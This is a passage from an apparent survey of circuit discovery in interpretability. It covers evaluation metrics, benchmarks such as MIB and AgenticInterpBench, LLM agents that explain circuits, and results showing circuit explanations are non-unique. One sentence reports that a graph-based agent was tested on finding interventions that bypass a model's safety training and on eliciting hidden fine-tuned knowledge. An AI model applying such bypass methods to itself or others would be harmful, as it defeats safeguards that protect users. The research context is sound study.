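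The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on the first position but 0.27 on the eighth. The 7 pairs with no transfer are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, one variant may use just part of the mechanism that the other needs.

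Their alternative, data-driven circuit discovery, uses EAP-IG to find which edges matter on each example, groups examples with similar patterns, and then runs an ordinary search on each group. On datasets that mixed different tasks, every group contained examples from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in the 7 pairs that did not transfer. In four of those pairs, different groups' circuits clearly covered different variants, compared with two pairs when the groups were random. For the other 129 pairs, the method's groups were not consistently better than random ones.

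The method therefore detects large differences between mechanisms more reliably than small ones. For the variants of a single task, Rai and colleagues also specified the number of groups, because the automatic choice produced too many. The groups depend on EAP-IG scores, so an edge that the scores miss can't help to separate the examples. The groups also have no descriptions, so a researcher still has to guess what the examples in each group have in common and test the guess.

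## How well the methods recover known circuits

To test whether a search finds the right circuit, researchers compare its result with a reference circuit. The reference is either a circuit they built into the network or a published one they treat as correct. The search scores well if it returns the same components or edges.

### Built-in and published circuits

Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a short program into transformer weights. The program fixes what each component does, so researchers know the circuit exactly. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr networks. One reverses a list, turning 0, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 0. The other calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so a, x, b, x gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

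Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. In 2024, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues introduced InterpBench, a set of small transformers meant to be more realistic. They trained each network to follow a chosen circuit by swapping internal values and rewarding the answer that the intended algorithm gives, as Geiger and colleagues did with their small "and" network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues also required that components outside the circuit not affect the output. Otherwise, a network could give the right answer after every swap inside the circuit and still do some of the computation elsewhere.

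Most tests use published circuits instead, especially those for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. These come from networks that nobody designed to contain a particular circuit, so they are closer to the cases researchers care about. But a published circuit is only researchers' best account of the network, so the reference may be wrong.

### Precision, recall and F1

Let $S$ be the set of edges that a search returns and $R$ the edges in the reference. Then

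$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of returned edges that are in the reference circuit, and recall is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the search returns. F1 combines the two and is low whenever either is low. If the reference circuit has 10 edges and the search returns 8, of which 6 are correct, precision is 6/8 = 75%, recall is 6/10 = 60%, and F1 is about 0.67. A search that returned every edge in the network would have 100% recall but very low precision, so its F1 would also be low.

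The same formulas work for components. All nine heads in ACDC's main IOI example were in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, which gives a precision of 100%, a recall of 35% and an F1 of 0.51. Franco and Crovella traced attention with singular vectors, with a precision of 52%, a recall of 69% and an F1 of 0.59 against the same circuit. Choosing heads at random would give a precision of about 18%, because the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

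Some success rates can be mistaken for recall but are easier to achieve. ACDC found all five component types in the Greater-Than circuit, which requires finding only one component of each type. All 68 edges it found were in the reference circuit, so its precision was 100%, but precision doesn't measure how many reference edges it missed.

Every search has a setting that controls how large its circuits are, and changing it affects precision and recall. Conmy and colleagues therefore ran each method at many settings and plotted recall against the false positive rate, the share of edges outside the reference circuit that the method returned. The area under this curve, or AUC, is 1 for a method that can return the whole reference circuit and nothing else. If a method ranks the edges, the AUC is the chance that a random edge in the reference circuit ranks above a random edge outside it, so guessing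 gives 0.5.

A search can have a good AUC but poor precision because circuits are a small part of the network. The IOI reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used has 1,041 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. A search that found 80% of those edges and wrongly returned 5% of the others would return about 830 correct edges and 1,550 incorrect ones, giving a precision of 35% and an F1 of 0.49.

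The AUC can also understate how well a method does, because Conmy and colleagues joined the points on each curve by assuming that between two settings a method does no better than at the stricter one. A method that offers only one circuit, with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%, does far better than guessing, but its AUC is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A score below 0.5 in these tests therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method did worse than chance.

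### What the searches recovered

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components, much as Edge Pruning does over edges. Head importance scoring is almost the same as attribution patching applied to whole components. Because both methods select components, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between the selected components as part of the circuit each method found. This puts the two methods at a disadvantage when the known circuit uses only some of those edges.

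These are the AUCs for recovering edges, with activations from corrupted prompts as the replacements:

| Reference circuit | What the search tried to preserve | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Full output distribution | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Task score | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | Full output distribution | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
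| Greater-Than | Task score | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Full output distribution | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Task score | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Tracr, share of "x" | Task score | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, list reversal | Task score | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

ACDC did best on all three published circuits when the goal of the search was to preserve the full output distribution, as measured by KL divergence. But the settings mattered more than the method. On IOI, ACDC scored about 0.05 higher than subnetwork probing. When the goal was to preserve the logit difference instead, ACDC's score was 0.28 lower and head importance scored highest.

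The replacement values mattered just as much, and no choice was best on every task. Using zeros let ACDC recover both Tracr circuits perfectly but lowered its AUC on IOI from 0.869 to 0.539. One likely reason for the poor result on list reversal is that the position the network must copy from depends on the list's length, not its contents. If the corrupted list is equally long, the components that compute this position carry the same values in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. The researchers could see which replacement worked because they knew the correct circuits, but someone searching for an unknown circuit would have to choose without that knowledge.

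Later methods improved on these results. In Syed and colleagues' tests, edge attribution patching had a higher average AUC than ACDC. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. They also checked how often a circuit's prediction exactly matched the model's. Edge Pruning was the most faithful method on all four of their tasks, with its largest lead on IOI.

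*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes a method that splits each activation into the part that came from a chosen source and everything else. The paper uses 25 IOI sentences to find a circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, and reports "significant but not perfect agreement" with Wang and colleagues' results.

Methods that trace attention on a single prompt seem to do about as well as the patching methods. Franco and Crovella tested ACC on IOI, Greater-Than and gendered pronouns, using the first published circuit for each task and model as the reference, and found that it performed comparably to the baselines. An earlier version of the ACC++ paper, *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026), repeated these tests and found that ACC++ performed as well as ACC.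 Neither method uses contrasting prompts, so both reached similar scores with less preparation. Always using the first published circuit prevents researchers from choosing a reference that favors their method, but the first account of a circuit is also the one that others have had the least chance to correct.

### One reference for many prompts and positions

A single-prompt trace is also hard to score against a published circuit, because the published circuit describes an average over many prompts. If a model uses some edges only when the correct name comes first, a perfect trace of a prompt with the names in the other order will omit those edges and have lower recall.

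The differences between prompts can be large. Franco and colleagues measured the distance between the IOI circuits of different prompts, based on how much the circuits overlap. In GPT-2 small, the average distance among prompts with the correct name first was 0.98 times the average over all prompts, and among the other prompts it was 0.96 times. The two groups are about the same size, so circuits from different groups must be, on average, only about 6% further apart than circuits from the same group. Name order therefore explains only a little of the variation, even though it separates the circuits into visible clusters. A separate reference circuit for each order would still match many individual prompts poorly.

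Most automatic searches give each edge one score for the whole prompt, so they have to include it at every token or at none. In the IOI circuit, S-Inhibition Heads pass their signal to the Name Movers at the final "to". A circuit that doesn't distinguish token positions also keeps that connection at "store" and "drink", where it may do nothing useful. Adding up an edge's effects across tokens can also hide its importance. If an edge contributes +3 at one token and −3 at another, its total is zero and the search will drop it, although it matters at both.

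Position-aware searches score each edge separately at each position. This allows a smaller circuit to be equally faithful and can improve both precision and recall. Positions are hard to compare across sentences because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Researchers can solve this by marking spans with the same role, such as "first name", "second name" and "repeated name", and scoring edges between spans.

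The span markings are also a partial hypothesis, but about the text rather than any component. They group tokens that the researcher expects the model to treat alike. If the model treats tokens in the same span differently, the search will average over the difference. A researcher who knows a task well enough to mark its spans can improve an otherwise unguided search without guessing what any head does.

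### Scoring a circuit by its behaviour

Searches can also be compared without a reference circuit, by measuring how faithfully the circuits they find reproduce the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues argue that measuring overlap with a published circuit cannot replace this test. In their experiments, EAP and EAP-IG both found circuits that shared many components with earlier ones, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. Leaving out a few edges can barely change a circuit's overlap score and still break the computation.

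The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns faithfulness into two scores for a whole search. Let $m$ be a measure of performance such as the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $\varnothing$ the model with every edge ablated, and $C_k$ the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. Faithfulness is

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

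and the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when a search finds circuits, including small ones, that perform the task well. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is lower when the circuits behave like the model, and zero is the best score.

CPR and CMD can disagree because a circuit can outperform the model it came from. Suppose a search's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.4 over half the range of sizes and 0.6 over the other half. The CPR is 1.0, as if every circuit matched the model exactly, but the CMD is 0.4. Leaving the negative heads out of the IOI circuit could raise faithfulness above 1. A researcher looking for components that help with the task may not mind this omission, but explaining how the model works requires the negative heads too.

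Attribution methods and learned masks, both forms of unguided search, located circuits best in MIB's first results. For a network from InterpBench, MIB can also compare the edges a method returns with the circuit built into the network.

Performance scores can also mislead because a flexible search may find a subnetwork that performs the task even if the model doesn't use it. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with "reset" networks that lacked the trained ability to continue repeated text. All the methods matched the original output much better in the trained networks. But head importance and subnetwork probing could still improve their fit to the reset networks when they replaced activations with zeros, and subnetwork probing could do so to some extent with corrupted activations. These two methods are thus somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

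### How good the reference circuits are

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical tests to check six reference circuits against three criteria for an ideal circuit. The circuit should do the task as well as the full model, removing it should destroy the model's ability to do the task, and it should contain no unnecessary edges. The two circuits built with Tracr met the criteria. The four that researchers had discovered in trained models met them only in part, and to different degrees.

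Similarly, Conmy and colleagues expect the published circuits in their own comparison to contain unnecessary edges and to lack some that matter more. These errors lower a search's measured recall when it correctly leaves out an unnecessary edge, and its measured precision when it correctly finds a missing one.

The docstring results show that a method can recover a known circuit well even when that circuit only partly explains the model's behavior. ACDC's AUC of 0.982 on this task was the highest in the comparison, but the reference set of heads achieves only about 64% of the model's accuracy, measured above chance. ACDC was very good at finding what Heimersheim and Janiak had found, but the AUC doesn't measure whether it also found what they had missed.

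Using such circuits to judge searches that assume nothing about any component is also circular. Researchers traced the circuits with the help of hypotheses, so a search scores lower for finding anything those hypotheses led the researchers to skip. For example, Wang and colleagues set aside the Name Movers' keys, which Franco and Crovella later traced to heads in very early layers. A search that correctly returned those connections would have lower precision when measured against the original circuit.

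Agreement between ACDC and a known circuit can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because ACDC automates the researchers' own procedure and usually runs on the same prompts with the same kind of corruption. If those choices caused the researchers to miss a component, ACDC will probably miss it too, and the comparison will count the shared omission as a success. Agreement between an attention trace and a patched circuit is better evidence, because the two methods are less likely to make the same mistakes.

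For the same reason, these figures can't show whether tracing from hypotheses works better than unguided search. Wang and colleagues' trace would score 100% because the reference is the circuit they traced. A fair comparison needs a reference circuit that neither method produced, and Tracr and InterpBench provide networks with such circuits built in. Researchers could give people or programs descriptions of one component in such a network, make some of the descriptions too narrow or false, and measure how much of the built-in circuit each person or program recovers.

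None of the experiments above does this. The closest earlier work is by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and by Redwood Research, who repaired the induction hypothesis step by step and measured how much of the heads' effect each version preserved. They didn't measure how many upstream components someone would find by tracing from each version.

### Starting a search from different places

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) varied the starting point of a search, but not the quality of a hypothesis. Oskin trained a transformer with the same architecture as GPT-2 small and looked for small sets of components that are enough to produce a single prediction. The model has 46,080 components, each of which is one MLP neuron or one channel of one attention head. To test a set, Oskin kept it active at the position where the model makes the prediction, replaced all other components' outputs there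 with zeros, and checked whether the model still predicted the same token. Earlier positions ran normally.

The search has three steps:

1. Rank components by how much they add directly to the predicted token's logit. Start with the smallest group from the top of the ranking whose removal changes the prediction, which Oskin calls the required graph.
2. If this group can't produce the token alone, find the member whose output has fallen furthest below normal. Add the components that supply it, and repeat until the token comes out.
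3. Remove every member that the set can do without.

Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that the model made even with no components active at that position. For the rest, the search found sets with a median size of eight components. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction, and the eight with the largest direct contributions did so only 7% of the time. The largest contributors are therefore seldom enough by themselves, so the second step, which traces back to the components that feed into them, is important.

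Oskin then replaced the required graph with a random set of the same size and ran the other two steps as before. The search succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% when it started from the required graph. The resulting sets had a median size of six in both cases on this sample. Starting from the random set took about 50% more work.

But the two searches often found different sets. Their overlap, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in at least one set, was 0.31. Two random sets of the same sizes would have an overlap of 0.0004. About half the pairs of sets shared at least half their members, and a fifth had no members in common.

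An overlap of 0.31 is roughly that of two six-component sets that share three members (3/9 ≈ 0.33). If we treated one set as the reference, the other would have a precision and recall of 50%, even though each set produces the prediction without the other's remaining members. For the one in five pairs that share no members, both scores would be zero. A search with low recovery may therefore have found another sufficient set rather than failed. This fits Oskin's interpretation that the model has several sets of components that could each carry the answer.

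Which components belong in the reference circuit also depends on the question it is meant to answer. In Oskin's model, a median of 53 components account for 90% of the net contribution to a prediction, removing 13 is enough to change the prediction, and 8 are enough to produce it. A search that correctly identified 8 sufficient components would have a recall of at most 15% against the list of 53.

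These results suggest that a search can find a working set of components even from a poor starting set, and that a good starting set saves effort. They are much weaker evidence about poor hypotheses. The required graph only ranks components by contribution, so neither starting set was a hypothesis about what a component does, such as "this is an induction head." Oskin also checks every step against the known answer, which allows the search to recover from a bad start.

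The repair step also treats both starts alike. It chooses suppliers by what they contribute, so a badly chosen starting component can't rule out a real input to another component. A researcher who uses a wrong label to decide where to look can miss such an input, as happened when the standard induction hypothesis ruled out the path behind parroting.

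## Language-model agents that propose and test hypotheses

Unguided searches return circuits without descriptions, and until recently people had to write the descriptions. Language-model agents can now do part of this work. They can run code, read the results and decide what to try next, so they can guess what a component does, test the guess and revise it. Most of these systems start with a known circuit, and the agent only has to explain its parts.

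### How HyVE explains a component

Khan and colleagues built a system called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). It starts with a list of a circuit's components and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and works on one component at a time:

1. The agent observes the component. It writes and runs code to inspect attention patterns or activations, without changing anything in the network.
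2. It writes a short hypothesis about what the component computes, which tokens it uses and what it contributes downstream.
3. It designs an experiment that intervenes on the component, such as ablation or activation patching, and states what result the hypothesis predicts.
4. It runs the experiment and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. An ambiguous result should count as a refutation.
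5. After a refutation, it returns to step 2 with the failed hypothesis added to its prompt. After three failures, it keeps its latest guess as a tentative explanation and moves on.

Once it has been through every component, the agent writes a one-sentence description of each and infers what task the circuit performs.

One test network calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, HyVE first compared the outputs of the first layer's MLP on different letters. The output for "x" was a distance of about 2.65 from the outputs for other letters, which were at most 0.07 from each other. The agent guessed that the MLP detects whether the current letter is "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output on an "x" with its output on another letter, then did the reverse. The network's answers shifted almost as if the letter had changed, with normalised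 effects of about 0.97 and 0.99.

The circuit's other component, a head in the second layer, averages the MLP's signal over the letters so far. An agent correctly described the head as calculating the running fraction but wrongly added that it attends mostly to "x", when it attends equally to all of those letters. An agent also planned an experiment that could not have revealed this mistake, which was to ablate the head and check whether the running fraction became less accurate. That would happen with either attention pattern.

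This small error would mislead a researcher tracing the circuit upstream. A head that attends mostly to "x" needs information about the letters in its keys, but a head that attends equally to all the letters needs that information only in its values. Relying on the description, the researcher would look for a connection to the head's keys that the network doesn't need.

### What happens after a refutation

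Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on Llama 3 8B, which was not built to contain a known circuit. The model had to complete sums of the form "A + B + C =", and the agent had to explain ten components that the researchers had selected using a published circuit as the starting point.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 observed that head 16.1 attends mostly to the third number, C, and guessed that it is the main route by which C reaches the end of the prompt. Ablating the head should then have made the model fail, but accuracy did not drop. The agent's second guess was that head 16.1 is a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31. It ablated all three, and accuracy fell well below its level with only the other two ablated. The researchers' own measurements show the same pattern:

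| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 15.3 | 75% |
| 15.3 and 15.31 | 41% |
| 15.3, 15.31 and 16.1 | 12% |

The first guess was right about what the head carries but wrong about how much the model normally depends on it. The agent could correct this because the other two heads were on its list. If it had started with head 16.1 alone, it would have had to find the other two first.

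Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct and two partly correct. For GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only one right and seven wrong, often because it relied on the logit lens, a tool that converts a component's output directly into scores for the next token. This tool can mislead. For example, the output of the last layer's MLP strongly favoured the correct answer, but ablating that MLP lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

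### Scores on AgenticInterpBench

For a larger test, Khan and colleagues created AgenticInterpBench from 84 of the InterpBench networks, which were built to contain known circuits. They used the program behind each network to label 163 components in total. The circuits have about two components on average and ten at most.

The agent gives each component one of five tags. An indicator detects a property of a token, a mapper transforms the value at each position separately, and a combiner merges several signals. An aggregator summarises several positions, and a router copies information from one position to another. Two language models grade the written descriptions as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower grade counts.

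| Agent's language model | Correct tags | Description score | Tasks identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing that every MLP is a mapper and every attention head is an aggregator would get 64% right. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 heads, 32 are aggregators. The description scores are more informative, but the best is only slightly above what an agent would get if every description were partly correct.

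Identifying the task is also weak evidence that an agent understands the circuit, because the agent sees examples of the network's inputs and outputs. HyVE's final prompt instructs it to prioritize the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Each identified 77% of the tasks, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

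Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark but by far the worst results on Llama. The Llama test covers only one circuit, but it suggests that success on small built-in circuits may not carry over to ordinary models, where many components correlate with the answer without causing it.

### Where the loop fails

The agents' initial hypotheses were seldom the main weakness. In a sample of 17 components, a researcher judged that 16 of the hypotheses from each of the three stronger models followed fully from the agent's observations. Seven of Qwen's did, because Qwen often added unsupported details.

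Testing the guesses caused more trouble, and some experiments did not address the hypothesis. For a network that detects spam words, one agent guessed that an MLP combines features from earlier tokens. The agent planned to patch the MLP on spam words and ablate one of its neurons. These experiments might show that the MLP matters, but not whether it uses earlier tokens.

Other experiments never ran because of errors in their code. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2 compared with 1.24 for Claude, but nearly half of its code failed. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions and token positions that were off by one. Claude's code was much more reliable, so Claude reached a supported hypothesis more often despite its weaker designs. The design ratings are rough, since the two human raters agreed much less about them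 than about the final descriptions.

To measure what each stage adds, Khan and colleagues also skipped validation and kept the first hypothesis. The description score fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the model, so most of the score came from the first guess. Researchers can still use validation to learn which guesses have some causal support, but only if the experiment tested the claim and the code worked. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible so that people can review them.

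### An agent that seemed to match the experts

AgenticInterpBench leaves out InterpBench's two IOI networks because a language model might remember the published circuit instead of analysing the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) found that such recall is a problem in practice.

One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, analysed six published circuits of 8 to 64 components. Two were circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The others covered Greater-Than, acronyms, the colours of objects and which object is in which box. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to distinguish between them, using about 14 tool calls on average. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 tried to match the descriptions to those in the original papers.

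The agent's descriptions seemed competitive with the experts', though they seldom matched perfectly. Descriptions from a much simpler system also seemed competitive. In that system, Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote each description in one pass. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve its score.

The published answers used to score the agent were part of the problem. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may fit IOI prompts better than general text, but an agent that described the head more accurately could still lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

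Claude could also recall some of the answers without running any experiments. When asked about the IOI circuit, it listed the Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads by layer and number. This was easy to miss during the analysis because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly did not use the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. For the task about objects in boxes, Claude did not report knowing the paper but could still guess an algorithm much like the published one.

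Haklay and colleagues tested how much memory mattered by mixing the results of the IOI experiments with randomly shuffled versions. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so both systems were using the experimental evidence. Smaller shares made little difference, perhaps because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

### Testing explanations by swapping heads

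Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need published answers. If two heads have the same function, giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers swap the query and key weights (KQ) separately from the value and output weights (OV). The distance between two heads is

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

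where each JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much one of the swaps changes the probabilities of the next token. The agent's groups score well if heads are closer to members of their own group than to heads in other groups. The score, called a silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1.

| How heads were grouped | Average score, lowest to highest across five circuits |
|---|---|
| Published groups | 0.02 to 0.21 |
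| Agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| One-pass system | −0.09 to 0.02 |
| Random groups | −0.28 to −0.18 |

Both systems did better than random grouping, but neither was consistently better than the other. In four of the five circuits, higher-scoring groups tended to agree more closely with the published ones. In Pythia's IOI circuit, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

An agent could group the right heads but give the group a false label without affecting the score on this test, so the descriptions still need to be checked. The test may also penalise correct groups, because swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job would disrupt both if they read from different directions in the residual stream. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that does not solve several of the problems they found.

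### Finding and describing features

Agents can also look for relevant components themselves. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which accepts requests such as "find features selective for Spanish text". One part, FeatureFinder, runs groups of prompts through the model, looks for clusters in the activations and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active for one group than for the rest. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

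The remaining features were significantly more active on the intended kind of text than on random text for five language families and for code, mathematics and harmful content. This test is fairly easy to pass, since FeatureFinder chooses features for this sort of difference. The search finds features that correlate with a topic, not the upstream components that cause a particular feature to activate.

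The other part, FeatureExplainer, improves a description through repeated tests. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then scores the hypothesis on seven measures and uses the lowest scores to guide the next revision. One feature's original description concerned "knowledge and understanding" in discussions of technology. After revision, the leading descriptions all identified informal French phrasing. For another feature, descriptions about code and equations scored about as well as descriptions about medical research, so the system flagged the feature as having more than one meaning.

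A revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. If the original and four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The percentages therefore don't show that a typical revision is better than the original, although the French example shows that some are.

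*From Input to Output* (2026) describes a newer agent that keeps three linked hypotheses about a feature: what activates it, what it does to the output, and how the two are related. The agent can revise any of them after a failed test. Covering the output addresses one of the faults identified in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit, labels that describe only a feature's input.

### Reading a graph and following its edges

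An attribution graph already contains the connections between features, so an agent can explain it without running a search. Patel and colleagues' pipeline groups the features in a graph, and *ADAG* (2026) also automates the grouping and description of a traced circuit. Circuit Oracle (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using the graph to answer questions, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features.

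Circuit Oracle's agents move through the graph over several steps, inspecting features and the edges between them. They can also use tools to change a feature's activation. Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: detecting spurious features, eliciting knowledge that models were fine-tuned to hide, and finding interventions that bypass a model's safety training. On each task, it roughly matched or outperformed specialised methods that don't use the graph.

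Circuit Oracle is the closest of these systems to tracing from a partial hypothesis, because the agent's interpretation of one feature can influence which edge it follows next. But the graph lists the possible edges before the agent starts, so a bad label can only lead the agent to follow the wrong edge. The comparison doesn't show whether reading the labels helped, since the alternatives didn't use the graph. Researchers could test this by comparing Circuit Oracle with a program that follows the strongest edges and ignores the labels.

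### From an explanation to the next component

None of these agents has been shown to use a rough explanation of one component to find the rest of an unknown circuit. HyVE includes its earlier findings in the prompt when it moves to a new component, but the list of components is fixed. Khadka's reinforcement-learning agent searches for a circuit without interpreting any of the components.

*Mechanist* (2026) automates a wider research cycle. A person supplies a research question, and separate agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. Researchers could give such a system a tracing task, but its hypotheses also draw on a database of published findings. If it recovered a well-known circuit, they would have to rule out that it had found the answer in that database.

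There is no direct comparison between unguided search and agents that trace circuits from their own hypotheses. Such a comparison could start the agent from HyVE's descriptions of components in the InterpBench networks, some of which are correct and some wrong, and allow ACDC the same number of forward passes as the agent. The larger circuits would be the most useful, because there is little left to find in a circuit with only two components.

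## When a wrong hypothesis passes the tests

A hypothesis that scores 100% on a test can still be wrong, because an incompatible hypothesis may also score 100% on it. In a very small network, researchers can see how often this happens by trying every possible explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for two approaches. One finds a circuit and then interprets it, as unguided search does. The other guesses an algorithm and then looks for it in the network, as causal abstraction does.

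### Counting every explanation of a small network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

Researchers looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork by itself, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A labelling was valid if each neuron's value always followed from the values of the neurons feeding it. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

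The same activations can fit more than one label, depending on the threshold a researcher chooses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither of its two inputs is true, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.5 as "true" will find that the neuron fits the label "or" gate perfectly, while one who sets the threshold at 1.5 will find that it fits "and" gate perfectly.

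The ambiguity remained when Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm. They took just two formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could store the formulas' intermediate values. They found 159 placements of these values with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each formula. They therefore couldn't tell from a perfect score which formula the network used or where it stored the values.

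The number of valid explanations rose steeply when they repeated the experiment with other logic gates and wider networks:

| Method | Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

These figures leave out networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm. The search behind the second row considered only short logical formulas, which excluded most alternatives in advance, so its smaller numbers don't show that starting from an algorithm is safer. The search would also have failed on a network that used anything other than a short formula.

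Networks with two true-or-false inputs are also an extreme case, because four input combinations can distinguish only a few hypotheses. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

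### A mapping flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a variable by rotating a layer's activations, which limits it to variables stored along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They replaced the rotation with any reversible function $\phi$, so that a swap between a base input $b$ and a source input $s$ becomes

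$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big((I - P)\,\phi(h_b) + P\,\phi(h_s)\big)$$

where $P$ again selects the coordinates to copy. They proved that some $\phi$ will then match any algorithm for a task to any network perfectly, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
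- The steps of the algorithm can be placed in order along the network's layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second condition, that every input leaves a distinct activation, lets $\phi$ encode exactly which input the network received. The third, that each answer has an activation that produces it, lets $\phi^{-1}$ return an activation that produces whatever the algorithm predicts. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

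The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, and finding it could require perfect knowledge of the network. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings on examples and scored them on new ones. They used IOI and a simple algorithm that records the order of the names and then picks one. With a reversible neural network as $\phi$, they reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. Linear mappings scored near 100% only once the model was fully trained.

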